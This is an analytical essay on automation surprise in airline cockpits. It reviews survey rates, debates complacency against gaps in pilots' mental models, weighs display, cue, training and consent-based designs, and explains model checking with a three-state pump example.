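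The two pilots also failed to share what they knew. The captain never mentioned the repeated trimming, and the first officer may not have known about it. The aircraft was correctly trimmed when the captain finally handed over control, so the first officer could not have told from how it was flying how much the captain had been correcting it. The captain's silent corrections may have hidden the problem, much as the autopilot did in Norman's fuel-leak case.

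## How common are surprises, and does complacency explain them better?

The most direct estimate of how often automation surprises pilots on ordinary flights comes from a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots; fatal accidents are a poor guide. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, estimate about three surprises per pilot per year. Fewer than 10 per cent led to an undesired aircraft state, such as a wrong altitude or an unsafe speed. They estimate that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report only once every one to three years. De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the same survey and add that only one pilot reported damage to the aircraft.

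### Where the figure of three a year comes from

Nobody counted these surprises as they happened. The pilots said how many flights ago their last one was, and Hurts and de Boer explain how they turned this into a rate in a paper in the *Proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society Europe Chapter 2015 Annual Conference* (2016). A pilot who answers at a random moment will, on average, be halfway between one surprise and the next. If the last surprise was *N* flights ago, the estimated share of flights with a surprise is therefore

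1 / (2 × (*N* − 0.5)).

The 0.5 allows for pilots who include the surprising flight itself in their count. A pilot whose last surprise was 20 flights ago gets a rate of one surprise every 39 flights.

Twenty flights was the median answer, but the mean was 71, because some pilots had gone much longer without a surprise. With answers this uneven, the yearly figure depends heavily on how one averages them:

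| Method | Surprises per pilot per year |
|---|---|
| Average the gaps between surprises, then convert to a rate | 2 |
| Take the median of the pilots' rates | 5 |
| Take the mean of the pilots' rates | 17 |

The highest figure is almost certainly much too high. A pilot who had a surprise on the latest flight is counted as having one on every flight, a rate of 1, and a few such pilots raise the mean. If every pilot had a 1 per cent chance of a surprise on each flight, the mean of the estimated rates would still be about 3 per cent. The safest reading of "three a year" is "a few times a year".

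The pilots averaged 23 flights a month, so three surprises a year is about one every 90 flights. An airline with 500 flights a day would then have about 5 to 11 surprises a day, depending on how often the same event surprises both pilots.

The survey relied on memory and volunteers, which could bias the estimate in either direction. Pilots forget minor surprises, which makes the last one seem longer ago and lowers the estimated rate. Pilots with a surprise to describe were probably more willing to take part, which raises the estimate. Most participants came through the airline KLM, the pilots' union and the national aerospace laboratory, so the rate may differ at airlines with other aircraft and training.

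De Boer and Hurts found that surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex flight modes and in duty periods of over eight hours. The evidence on complex modes is mixed. In their conference paper on the survey, Hurts and de Boer found no significant overall relationship between the degree of automation and the frequency of surprises. About two-thirds of the surprises happened with the flight management system guiding the aircraft both horizontally and vertically, or in approach mode. But airliners spend much of their time in these modes, so this does not show that the modes are riskier.

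### What other surveys and reports add

Earlier surveys measured pilots' opinions about surprises rather than how often they happened. More than half of the pilots in Wiener's study of Boeing 757 crews agreed that the automation still surprised them. In 1998, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward's *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation* put a similar statement to Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at another US airline. Of 2,909 questionnaires, 562 came back usable. The average answer was 3.37 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These pilots agreed slightly less than Wiener's did, although they typically had more than twice as many hours on the aircraft.

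Pilots who are surprised once a year and pilots who are surprised weekly could both agree with the statement, so these surveys cannot confirm the Dutch rate. They do suggest that surprises persisted as pilots got used to automation. The pilots also tended to disagree that there were modes they did not understand (2.48 on average). Either something other than poorly understood modes was surprising them, or they were unaware of the gaps in their mental models, as some pilots in the simulator studies were.

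Incident reports give more detail about what goes wrong, but not how often it happens, because nobody knows how many events go unreported. Trippe and Mauro found their 234 surprises among 558 automation-related reports and could identify the trigger in 213. Pilot actions set off 66 per cent, and the automation or another aircraft system 24 per cent. Most of these pilot actions had an outside prompt. In 52 per cent of them, the pilot was trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control, and in another 20 per cent the pilot was dealing with an equipment problem. More than half of the 234 surprises came during arrival and approach, and only 13 per cent in cruise.

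In 64 per cent of the reports, the aircraft's speed or flight path had changed substantially before the crew noticed. In the Dutch survey, fewer than 10 per cent of surprises led to an undesired state. The two figures measure different things, but they also differ because a pilot has more reason to file a report after missing an altitude than after brief confusion.

*Aircraft automation and human performance* (Hörhager, 2025) analysed 496 first-hand reports that pilots sent to NASA's incident database between 2017 and 2024. The problems included breaches of altitude and airspace limits, unstable approaches, terrain alerts and errors in programming the flight management system. Some pilots also described distraction, loss of skill and dependence on the automation. The older problems have therefore continued, but the reports were chosen because they involved trouble with automation, so they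 cannot show whether such trouble has become rarer.

The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) draws on a wider range of evidence. The working group brought together regulators, industry and researchers, including Woods and Sarter, to update the FAA's 1996 study. It found mode selection errors in 27 per cent of the accidents it reviewed, and airlines described indirect mode changes as common.

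The working group also used records from observers who sat in the cockpit on normal flights. Pilots' use of modes contributed to more than 40 per cent of the poor or marginal ratings for their use of automation during climb and descent. Reading out and cross-checking the modes, as procedures required, did not fully protect crews from confusion. The crews who avoided confusion did so by anticipating what a mode would do, and they knew and discussed more than the procedures required. This is good evidence that mental models matter, because it does not depend on pilots' own recollections.

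### The case for complacency

The working group also found that pilots were overconfident in the automation in about a quarter of the accidents, which supports complacency as an explanation.

Parasuraman and Manzey published the best-known version of this explanation in 2010. As de Boer and Dekker describe it, too much trust in a system biases people's attention, so they take in less of the information that would reveal a problem and lose track of the situation. This tendency grows as long as nothing contradicts the trust, a process similar to what psychologists call learned carelessness, but a single visible failure may reduce trust considerably. Parasuraman and Manzey also include automation bias, in which people rely on an automated aid's answer instead of looking for information themselves.

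Pilots can become complacent without being lazy. Parasuraman and Manzey allow that the process can be unconscious and that system design and the situation also affect it. The PARC/CAST working group gives several reasons for over-reliance that have little to do with character: the systems are very reliable, some airlines tell pilots to use them whenever possible, and some pilots doubt their own skill at flying by hand.

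De Boer and Dekker object that terms such as "complacency" explain nothing and only blame the operator. The objection has some force, because calling a pilot complacent requires knowing how much checking would have been enough. Without that standard, "the pilot was complacent" may only mean that the pilot missed something. But trust may still affect attention, and researchers can measure this effect by varying a system's reliability and recording how often people check it.

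### An alternative based on explanations

In 2016, Rankin, Woltjer and Field proposed instead that crews interpret what they see using their current explanation of the situation, and keep that explanation while the evidence roughly fits. They are surprised when they realise that it no longer fits. They may then need only a quick adjustment, or they may have to question the whole explanation and look for another.

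At Schiphol, for example, idle thrust looked right at first. If trust was the problem, the crew didn't watch the airspeed because they relied on the autothrottle to control it. In Rankin and colleagues' account, the crew could have seen the speed falling and thought this was normal until it dropped below the speed they wanted.

The two accounts lead to different remedies. Parasuraman and Manzey want to make users more resistant to complacency and bias. Rankin and colleagues want crews to practise with ambiguous and conflicting information so they get better at revising their explanations.

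Complacency and gaps in mental models could both explain why weak feedback leads to surprises. A pilot who sees no sign of trouble may trust the automation more, and may also keep a wrong idea of what it is doing for longer. Evidence that feedback matters therefore cannot show which explanation is right.

### De Boer and Dekker's test

De Boer and Dekker identified three questions in the Dutch survey on which they thought the accounts made different predictions:

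| Question about the last surprise | Expected if complacency is the cause | Expected if crews revise an explanation | Pilots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did your trust in the system fall? | Yes, considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no loss of trust, and 9% a large loss |
| Who discovered the surprise? | Often an alert or the other pilot | Usually the pilot | 89% noticed it themselves, 7% through an alert and 5% through a colleague |
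| What caused it? | Too much trust or poor awareness of the situation | Poor knowledge of the automation | 63% cited a system malfunction |

They conclude that all three results fit Rankin and colleagues' account better. The evidence is weaker than this suggests.

The result on trust is compatible with complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey held only that one failure may reduce trust considerably, and 41 per cent of the pilots reported some loss of trust. Some of the surprises were too trivial to affect anyone's trust. One pilot described an aircraft turning back towards the start of an approach after someone had reprogrammed the computer. The pilot knew why it had happened and was surprised only for a fraction of a second.

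De Boer and Dekker report that the pilots' answers about trust were very unlikely to be random (*p* < 0.001), but their test rules out only an even spread across the six possible ratings, which neither account predicts. The result would have been just as significant if 59 per cent of the pilots had lost nearly all their trust.

Self-rated trust may also be the wrong thing to measure. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that researchers have found no strong link between how much people say they trust a system and how poorly they monitor it. This is a problem for the complacency explanation, but it also means that trust ratings are weak evidence against it.

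The finding that 89 per cent noticed the surprise themselves is even less informative. De Boer and Hurts asked pilots to recall the last time they exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", which favours events the pilots noticed themselves. The figure is also hard to explain because a cockpit has two pilots. When one points out a problem to the other, the first could report "I noticed it" and the second "a colleague pointed it out". If all the pilots reported such events, the two answers would be about equally common. A ratio of 89 to 5 is possible only if both pilots usually notice at once, or if pilots tend to remember their own discoveries and forget their colleagues'.

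De Boer and Dekker consider a similar explanation, that pilots protect their self-esteem by remembering that they resolved the problem, but call it "slightly far-fetched". There is some reason to take it more seriously. Air traffic control discovered none of the surprises in the Dutch survey, but in the incident reports Trippe and Mauro studied, controllers noticed 20 per cent of all problems, and 69 per cent of deviations from course, before the pilots or at the same time. Pilots may be more likely to report an event that a controller has noticed, so the true share for all surprises is probably lower than 20 per cent.

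Both sources miss mismatches that nobody discovered. This is a particular problem for testing complacency, because a pilot who never checks the automation may have few surprises to report.

### Did the automation really malfunction?

The causes that pilots gave would be the strongest support for de Boer and Dekker's conclusion, but that support depends on what the pilots meant by "malfunction". De Boer and Dekker say the system may have been broken, may have followed its logic but failed to do what its designers intended, or may have worked as intended while the pilot misunderstood it. They think misunderstanding was the usual reason, because aircraft systems have to meet strict reliability standards.

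Automation can look broken when it is working. Mauro and colleagues asked pilots to explain why an aircraft stayed on its old heading after a pilot had correctly entered a change of runway. Only 29 per cent gave entirely acceptable explanations. A new runway can leave a gap in the programmed route, and the computer may then hold the last heading instead of closing the gap. The same change works if the pilot makes it before a point that both approaches share. To a pilot who does not know this, the computer seems to respond inconsistently.

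However, the reliability of aircraft systems does not show that most of the reported malfunctions were misunderstandings. Malfunctions may be rare, but they need not be common to explain surprises, which are also rare. If a pilot has three surprises a year and 63 per cent come from real malfunctions, a malfunction causes a surprise only about once every 145 flights. The PARC/CAST working group reports that observers noted an aircraft malfunction on 20 per cent of normal flights. Most of these would not have made the automation behave oddly, but a small fraction would be enough to produce that rate of surprises.

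Trippe and Mauro attributed 24 per cent of the surprises in their US reports to the automation or another aircraft system. If the same share of the Dutch surprises had such a cause, more than a third of the reported malfunctions could be genuine. The comparison is uncertain because the US reports rarely had enough information to verify that a system had failed.

De Boer and Dekker also calculate percentages for different causes from different totals. They give malfunctions as a share of the 180 surprises, but too much trust as a share of the 315 reasons pilots gave (pilots could choose more than one). Pilots cited too much trust 38 times, which is 12 per cent of the reasons but 21 per cent of the surprises. Both the preprint and the published article have this problem.

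They do not state which total they used for wrong manual input (24 per cent) or lack of knowledge about aircraft systems (19 per cent). It was probably the number of surprises. If it were the number of reasons, the five causes they name would account for nearly all 315, leaving almost none for the other five options on the questionnaire. On that assumption, the causes compare as follows:

| Cause | Share of the 180 surprises |
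|---|---|
| System malfunction | 63% |
| Wrong manual input | 24% |
| Too much trust or complacency | 21% |
| Lack of knowledge about aircraft systems | 19% |
| Lack of situational awareness | 14% |

Pilots therefore seem to have blamed excessive trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge. De Boer and Dekker's conclusion about causes holds only if many of the reported malfunctions were really misunderstandings. But when pilots rated how often each factor causes surprises in general, they rated lack of knowledge (3.1 out of 6) only slightly higher than excessive trust (2.9).

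Self-reports may not settle whether a surprise came from a gap in the pilot's knowledge or from too little checking, because a pilot who is unaware of either may blame the machine. It would be better to compare each pilot's account with flight data and maintenance records. If the system had worked as designed, an interviewer could then ask what the pilot had expected, and why.

### Trust and experience

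Experienced pilots should have more surprises if complacency is the main cause, because years of reliable automation should make them more trusting. They should have fewer if the main cause is gaps in their mental models, which they have had more time to fill.

Surveys suggest that more experienced pilots encounter fewer automation surprises. Hutchins and colleagues found that pilots with more hours in automated aircraft were less likely to agree that the automation surprised them, and de Boer and Hurts found more surprises among less experienced pilots. This pattern favours gaps in knowledge over complacency as an explanation, though not decisively. Experienced pilots who have stopped checking might notice fewer problems, and Mauro and colleagues found that experienced pilots were no better at explaining surprises.

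Excessive trust and poor understanding can also occur in the same person. Hutchins and colleagues found a pattern in pilots' answers that they interpreted as seeing automation as "magic". Pilots who fit this pattern felt that automation helped them stay ahead of the aircraft, but they misunderstood the automation's modes and found it surprising. Of the 547 pilots in the analysis, one group of 105 scored very high on this pattern. It was weaker among pilots with more experience of automation. A pilot with this attitude could be both complacent and badly informed, so it would make little sense to ask which one caused a surprise.

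### How to test the three conditions directly

Even if complacency explains only some surprises, the surveys do not show that the risk is greatest when all three of Woods and Sarter's conditions are present, because they did not measure the conditions separately. To test the claim directly, researchers would have to vary each condition while holding the other two constant.

Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* treats inadequate mental models and inadequate information about the automation as two main causes that need different remedies. An experiment could separate them by giving pilots different training and different displays, and could also vary whether the system acts on its own. For example, pilots could fly a simulated climb in which a change from vertical-speed mode to level change mode means that the aircraft will reach a required altitude too late:

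| Condition | Pilots without the condition | Pilots with the condition |
|---|---|---|
| The system acts on its own | Select the new mode when told to | See the system change mode as the speed falls |
| Gap in the mental model | Learn when the mode activates and what it does, and pass a test | Do not learn this |
| Weak feedback | See where the aircraft will reach the altitude | See only the new mode annunciation |

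Researchers would randomly assign pilots to the eight resulting combinations. They would record whether each pilot expected the late arrival, when the pilot noticed the problem and how the pilot responded. They would also need to count the pilots who never noticed, since these pilots would otherwise appear to have had no problem.

Woods and Sarter's claim holds as long as the group with all three conditions has the most surprises. The results would also show whether the conditions make each other's effects worse. If 5 per cent of pilots are surprised with none of the conditions, and each condition alone adds 10 percentage points, then 35 per cent will be surprised with all three if the effects add up. A figure well above that would be evidence that the conditions make each other's effects worse.

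The same experiment could test complacency. Before the climb, half of the pilots in each group could fly several trouble-free trips, and the other half could see the automation fail. If trust is a major cause, the pilots who had trouble-free trips should check less and discover the problem later than pilots with the same training and display who saw a failure.

In the example where the effects add up, 25 per cent of pilots are surprised with two conditions and 35 per cent with three. The experiment would need about 325 pilots in each group, or 2,600 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance. The main simulator studies of the 737-300 and the 747-400 had twenty pilots each. Researchers could test each pilot several times, but a pilot who has just had one surprise will probably watch more closely for the next. They could also recruit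 non-pilots, but they would lack the mental models that come from years of flying.

None of the studies described so far varied all three conditions. In the 737-300 and 747-400 studies, for example, every pilot had the same displays, so neither study could show how much a better display would have helped.

A short experiment would also miss the effect of weak feedback on what pilots learn, because that effect may take months to appear. Researchers would have to follow pilots who fly with different displays, testing their knowledge at intervals, much as Hutchins did with pilots new to the A320.

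## Does improving one condition reduce surprises?

Researchers have mostly tried to improve one condition at a time. If better feedback alone reduced surprises, that would be good evidence that weak feedback helps cause them. The same reasoning applies to training that fills gaps in pilots' mental models and to designs that stop a machine from acting without approval. But researchers have rarely counted surprises in these experiments. They have usually measured an earlier step, such as whether a pilot notices a mode change. A pilot who notices the change may still not understand it or respond in time.

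### Displays that show what comes next

Woods and Sarter doubt that small adjustments to the mode annunciations would do much good. They want new displays that follow three principles:

1. Show transitions. The display should give pilots better feedback about events and changes.
2. Show the future. Pilots should be able to see what the automation ought to do next and when, whereas the displays of the time generally showed only the current settings.
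3. Show patterns. Pilots should be able to spot something abnormal at a glance, without having to read each item and put the items together themselves.

A side view of the flight, with the stored path drawn as a line, could have helped the 737 crew with the outdated cruise altitude. The aircraft's symbol would have sat 2,000 feet below the line for as long as the mismatch lasted. Woods and Sarter suggest a vertical profile display of this sort as a counterpart to the moving map, but warn that it is much harder to design.

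Some airliners now have a navigation display that includes a side view of the planned path. Billman, Mumaw and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance*, tested 19 first officers in a Boeing 737-700 simulator with this display. In one part of the flight, air traffic control slowed the aircraft, which left it too high for its planned path. Seven of the 18 pilots scored on this event did not handle it acceptably, so drawing the path is not enough for every pilot. The study can't show how much the side view helps, because all the pilots had it. The successful pilots tended to spend more time looking at the navigation display, though the groups were too small to rule out chance.

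In *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, Mumaw proposes an "interpreter" display that airlines could add to existing cockpits. It would show in simple graphics what the automation is doing and what it will do next. It could also reduce how much pilots need to know. A pilot who sees that the aircraft will stay level past the descent point does not have to remember that this is what VNAV ALT means.

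Mumaw describes only initial evaluation work on the interpreter display, so the display is still just a promising idea. Mumaw also reports that a few earlier redesigns removed or reduced pilots' confusion and errors. This evidence bears more directly on surprises than a count of noticed mode changes would. But a redesign may change several things at once, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from better feedback.

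### Cues that pilots can feel or glimpse

Pilots have to look straight at an annunciation to read it, and they can read only one thing at a time. Nadine Sarter and two of her students tested cues that pilots could notice while looking at something else.

The first experiment, by Aaron Sklar and Sarter, used vibration to signal changes in the automation. According to Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000), 21 flight instructors flew a simulator in three equal groups. One group had only visual cues, another had a wrist device that vibrated at each change, and the third had both. The pilots with only visual cues noticed 83 per cent of the changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. Pilots with the device responded to one event in about two seconds instead of five, and to most others about one second faster.

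Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* gives more detail and describes a second experiment, on peripheral vision, by Mark Nikolic and Sarter. In both experiments, instructors had to detect uncommanded mode changes while they flew and watched for other events, such as nearby traffic. Their workload varied from letting the autopilot fly to managing the automation themselves. Nikolic and Sarter compared the normal annunciation with a more conspicuous version and with a strip of light along the bottom of the screens.

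Both peripheral cues improved detection, but pilots still missed many changes. Pilots detected more changes with vibration, especially when they were busiest. Neither kind of cue made pilots worse at following the flight path or detecting other events. In a later study, Sarter and colleagues found that pilots missed more peripheral cues when the background was moving and contained objects of a similar colour, which is usual for modern cockpit displays.

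The cues also showed which of two kinds of mode change had occurred, either by their colour or by vibrating the inner or outer wrist. Pilots misidentified 7 of 168 changes (4 per cent) with vibration and 1 of 576 with the coloured peripheral cues. Vibration was better at getting pilots' attention, but they seem to have identified the kind of change slightly more accurately with colour.

These experiments measured detection and a very limited form of understanding, since the pilots did not have to work out what a mode change would do to the aircraft. How much better detection reduces surprises depends on how often pilots understand what they notice. Suppose that a pilot avoids a surprise only by both noticing a change and understanding it. The share of changes that still lead to a surprise would then be:

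| Share of noticed changes that pilots understand | If pilots notice 83% of changes | If pilots notice every change |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 25.3% | 10% |

Perfect detection removes about a seventh of the surprises in the first case and about three-fifths in the second, where pilots have good mental models. An experiment on feedback alone could therefore make feedback look more or less important depending on the participants' mental models.

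Monk's 1986 keyboard experiment measured errors instead of detection. Mode errors fell by a third when each keystroke made a sound that depended on the current mode. This supports the idea that feedback matters, although pressing a key is quite different from supervising a machine that acts on its own.

### When extra cues become a burden

The vibration experiment tested the device under easier conditions than a real flight. The instructors knew that detecting changes was part of their task, and they had not felt months of routine vibrations, as airline crews using the device would. The crews in Björklund's simulator study experienced about 43 mode changes per flight. A device that vibrated for every change would go off every minute or two on a flight of about an hour, mostly for changes that the crew had commanded or expected. Crews might soon stop paying attention to it.

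A designer could limit the vibrations to changes that the crew had not commanded. This would remove many unnecessary vibrations, but not those for routine automatic changes, such as levelling off at a selected altitude. To remove those too, the system would need to estimate what the pilot expects.

Pilots also sometimes missed a vibration when they were using the arm that wore the device, for instance to work the controls. A pilot struggling with an aircraft may therefore be less likely to feel a cue than one sitting back. Other vibrations in the cockpit could mask the cue too.

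Even a cue that pilots always notice interrupts what they are doing. Sarter describes research by McFarlane comparing ways to handle interruptions. When people had to respond immediately, they were prompt but made more mistakes on the interrupted task. When they could choose when to respond, they were more accurate on continuous tasks but risked waiting too long. An urgent mode change may justify an immediate interruption, but one that will not matter for an hour probably does not.

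Alarms that show how likely a problem is can reduce the harm done by false alarms. Sarter cites a display by Sorkin and colleagues that can indicate whether a failure is possible, probable or certain. Under high workload, people made better decisions about whether to interrupt what they were doing with this display than with an alarm that was only on or off. A similar cue for automation could distinguish a harmless mode change from one that will probably break an altitude limit, but only if the system has information about the limit.

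### Does training pilots to monitor work?

Billman and colleagues tested training on the first officers in their simulator. Each first officer flew two descents, had an hour of training and then flew two more. The captain, who was secretly working with the researchers, left the monitoring to the first officer and made scripted mistakes, such as selecting the wrong mode.

The trainers taught monitoring as an active search for understanding. Pilots learned to ask what they most needed to know next, find that information, compare it with what they expected and decide whether to act. They also read about when to share information with the other pilot, and recalled times they had done so on the flights they had just flown. The training encouraged habits like those the PARC/CAST working group had seen in crews who avoided mode confusion.

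The four descents contained 15 problems in total, and the researchers scored each pilot's response from 1 (clearly unacceptable) to 4 (ideal). The average score rose from 2.80 before training to 3.23 afterwards, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (*p* = 0.004). Thirteen of the 19 pilots improved, five got worse and one stayed the same. Training did not appear to speed up recovery, as pilots who solved a problem took about as long after training as before.

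Half of the pilots, roughly, started with the descents into Washington Dulles and half with those into Las Vegas, then switched. Their average scores suggest that the improvement was uneven:

| Descents | Pilots who had not yet had training | Pilots who had had training |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Dulles | 2.51 | 3.28 |
| Las Vegas | 3.17 | 3.19 |

Almost all the benefit of training appeared at Dulles. The Las Vegas problems were easier, which left less room for improvement, and the difference between the airports may be due to chance. Billman and colleagues found no significant interaction between training and the order of the descents. Still, a second experiment with different problems could easily show a larger or smaller effect.

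The study also had no control group, so the pilots may have improved because they had just practised in the simulator, or because they had learned not to rely on that particular captain. Those who did worst at first improved most, which may mean they had the most to learn, but would also happen if some had been unlucky the first time. The pilots flew the second pair of descents straight after training, so the study could not show how long any benefit would last.

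The scores measure whether pilots noticed a problem and dealt with it, which is more informative than detection alone. But some of the problems were not the kind that cause automation surprises. Six of the 15 involved an unsuitable mode, and in most of those the captain had selected it or failed to select a better one. Others involved a wrong altimeter setting or an awkward instruction from air traffic control. A pilot who gets better at catching a colleague's mistakes will not necessarily get better at predicting what the automation will do on its own.

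A later course, described in *Initial Measures Show Web-Delivered Learning Module Improves Pilots' Monitoring & Anticipation* (Billman, Corry and colleagues, 2025), used the same approach online. Thirty-eight pilots from US airlines took a multiple-choice test, completed an interactive tutorial and took another version of the test two days later. Their average score rose from 53.9 to 80.0 per cent, and 37 of them improved. Scores rose most, by 33.7 percentage points, on concepts that were probably new to the pilots, and least, by 17.1 points, on communication, which they already knew something about.

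Although the study had no control group, that pattern is what one would expect if the tutorial was responsible. But the test measured understanding of what the tutorial had just taught, and some questions only required pilots to match a term to an example. Billman and colleagues think the most important open question is whether what pilots learned carries over to a simulator.

Neither course taught pilots the rules for how modes change, so the courses are weak evidence about whether filling specific gaps in a mental model prevents surprises. A pilot may learn to check whether the autothrottle is controlling the airspeed and still reach the wrong conclusion, as a pilot unaware of HOLD might have on the Asiana flight.

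Teaching pilots to look at the displays in a fixed order may not help, though it would be simpler. In *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues (2021) analysed where the first officers looked. Successful pilots seemed to shift their attention to whichever display mattered most for the problem at hand. Zaal and colleagues therefore question whether instructors can identify a standard pattern worth teaching.

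### What training cannot easily fix

Airlines have limited time for training, and automation gives pilots more to learn. Woods and Sarter found that training departments coped partly by teaching only a basic set of modes and leaving pilots to learn the rest on ordinary flights. Pilots can then end up getting help with the easiest parts and learning the hardest alone. Woods and Sarter think this approach can work if the basic modes prepare pilots well to learn the others, and if the airline supports and checks their learning afterwards.

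Better teaching methods do not necessarily solve the problem. An airline that can teach the same material in less time can either teach more or shorten the course. Woods and Sarter say economic pressure leads airlines to shorten it. They argue instead for regular practice in realistic and varied situations throughout a pilot's career.

They also object to using training to make up for poor design. Retraining or removing the pilots who had trouble leaves the same complicated system in place for everyone else. A pilot can learn an exception that the designer could have removed, but then has to remember it for years in case it is ever needed.

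### Should the machine ask first?

A designer could keep a machine from acting on its own by making it ask for permission. Under management by consent, the system proposes an action and waits for the user to approve it. Under management by exception, the system can act without approval unless the user steps in to stop it.

For consent to make automation safer, the user has to understand the proposed action. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, studied this with clearances that air traffic control sends to the aircraft as digital messages. They distinguished two ways a proposed action can go wrong. In a goal conflict, the clearance is unsuitable or impossible, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine, but the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or carries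 it out in an undesirable way.

Thirty pilots each flew eight descents containing different conflicts. They often failed to detect the conflict before approving the action, especially when time was short. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, reports that implementation conflicts were particularly hard to detect and that pilots were most likely to miss those in which the automation did more than they expected. The Bangalore pilot faced a similar difficulty, because selecting a new altitude also changed the mode.

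Olson says the failures happened because pilots could not predict what the system would do and because it gave them poor feedback about its goals and actions. These are Woods and Sarter's other two conditions. Requiring consent ensures that a human instruction comes immediately before the machine acts, but the effects can still surprise a pilot who approved the action without foreseeing them.

The experiment measured whether pilots detected conflicts, not how often they were surprised later. It shows how consent can fail, but not whether the same pilots would have done better with a machine that acted on its own. The results on trust are harder to interpret. Pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected fewer conflicts, which is consistent with complacency. But pilots with low trust in the automation also detected fewer, the opposite of what complacency would lead us to expect. Perhaps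 those pilots were also the ones who understood the automation least.

In an earlier survey by Olson and Sarter, 206 airline pilots strongly preferred automation that needs their consent before it acts, mostly because it kept them in control. But they became more willing to let the automation act first when time was short, when workload was high or when the task was not critical. So their preference weakened in some of the situations where checking a proposal is hardest.

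### When waiting for approval is dangerous

The choice between consent and veto matters most when the pilot is too busy to respond:

| | The action was needed | The action was a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The machine waits for consent | Nothing happens, and the problem gets worse | Nothing happens, and no harm results |
| The machine acts unless vetoed | The action helps | The action does harm |

Suppose a protection system is right 95 out of every 100 times it activates. If it must wait for the pilot's consent and the pilot never responds in time, it misses 95 useful actions and avoids five harmful ones. Requiring consent is then better only if a harmful action does more than 19 times as much harm as missing a useful one.

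Waiting for the pilot's approval would usually be the wrong choice when the 737 changes from vertical-speed mode to level change. In the earlier climb example, the aircraft lost 20 knots in about 25 seconds, so a distracted pilot who did not answer the request could be left close to a stall. But even if a system is highly reliable on average, it may be wrong every time it acts on a flight where it relies on one faulty sensor, as MCAS was on the Lion Air flight.

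Consent also takes time. If each of the 43 mode changes on Björklund's flights had required three seconds of a pilot's attention, the crew would have spent about two minutes per flight on approvals, many of them close together during the approach. Pilots who approve dozens of harmless changes could also get into the habit of approving without looking, and the consent step would then add work but give little protection.

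A third possibility is to make uninstructed changes rarer or easier to predict, which Woods and Sarter consider a very high priority. Not every airline or pilot uses every mode, and modes that do the same job have different names on different aircraft. If a designer removes an exception to a rule, pilots no longer need to learn that exception, and the display no longer has to warn them about it. Simplifying the automation could therefore improve all three conditions, whereas consent mainly addresses one. However, some airlines would lose modes they find useful, and somebody would have to decide which ones to remove.

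### Why cockpits have changed so little

Mumaw reports that the interfaces on the newest airliners have changed little, despite the successful redesigns, and that mode confusion still contributes to safety events. Mumaw blames economics for the lack of change. Manufacturers want pilots to move between versions of an aircraft under a common type rating, a licence that covers them all. A new interface can put that rating at risk, raise training costs and make the aircraft harder to certify.

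Woods and Sarter had already described how each part of the industry looks to another for the solution. Trainers want designers to build systems that pilots can learn in the time available. Designers want better training and want air traffic control to adapt to what the automation can do. Each request may be reasonable, but a safer system benefits the whole industry, so each group can argue that somebody else should pay for it.

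## Can surprises be predicted before a system is used?

Removing a surprise from a specification is much cheaper than removing it from an aircraft that regulators have certified and pilots have learned to fly. Manufacturers usually look for problems by having test pilots fly a prototype in a simulator, but the pilots can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences of events. Computer scientists have developed a method that can supplement these tests. A computer compares the machine's rules with the rules a user probably believes it follows, and searches for any sequence of events after which the two no longer match.

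### A pump with three states

An analyst first describes the machine as a state machine, which is a list of its possible states and the events that move it from one state to another. The analyst then describes the user's mental model the same way.

An imaginary pump fills a water tank and has one button and one indicator. When the water reaches a sensor, the pump stops and waits in a state called Holding. The designer thought users might sometimes want extra water, so pressing the button in this state starts the pump again.

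| State | Indicator | If the user presses the button | If the water reaches the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | OFF | Filling | Off |
| Filling | ON | Off | Holding |
| Holding | ON | Filling | Holding |

The change from Filling to Holding is indirect, and the indicator reads ON in both states. A user could reasonably conclude that the pump has only two states, Off and On, and that the button switches between them. This works until the user presses the button with the tank full:

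| Event | Pump | Indicator | User's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Off | OFF | Off |
| User presses the button | Filling | ON | On |
| Water reaches the sensor | Holding | ON | On |
| User presses the button | Filling | ON | Off |

The user now thinks the pump is off, but it is running. The water is already at the sensor, so the tank will overflow unless somebody notices. The indicator still reads ON, so a user who looked again would see the mistake.

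A computer can find this sequence by model checking, which means exploring every state a system can reach to see whether some rule ever fails. Here the rule is that the user believes the pump is off exactly when it is off. The computer starts with the pump off and the user believing it is off, tries each event, and does the same from every new combination of pump state and belief. It stops when no new combinations remain or when one breaks the rule, in which case it prints the events that led there.

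One of several ways to remove the surprise is to have the indicator read "FULL: PRESS TO ADD WATER" in Holding, so that the user does not have to remember what the button does. A bare "HOLD" would help only users who already knew the rule, much as VNAV ALT helped only pilots who knew what it meant.

The user could instead learn all three states, which is enough if they can hear the pump stop. If they can't, they see ON and don't know whether the next press will stop or start the pump.

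The designer could also make the button turn the pump off from Holding. The user's two-state model would then be correct, and the indicator could stay as it is. A display therefore only has to distinguish the machine states that matter to the user.

### Which states does the user need to tell apart?

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a general test of this in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002). The analyst begins with the user's task and groups the machine's states according to which ones the user must tell apart to do it. The analyst then runs the machine alongside the user model, which can respond only to the user's own actions and to what the display shows. The display and user model are inadequate for the task if any of these can happen:

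- The user model puts the machine in the wrong group of states. Degani and Heymann call this an error state.
- The user can trigger a change that is missing from the user model, which they call a blocking state.
- The user model includes a change that the machine will not make, which they call an augmenting state.

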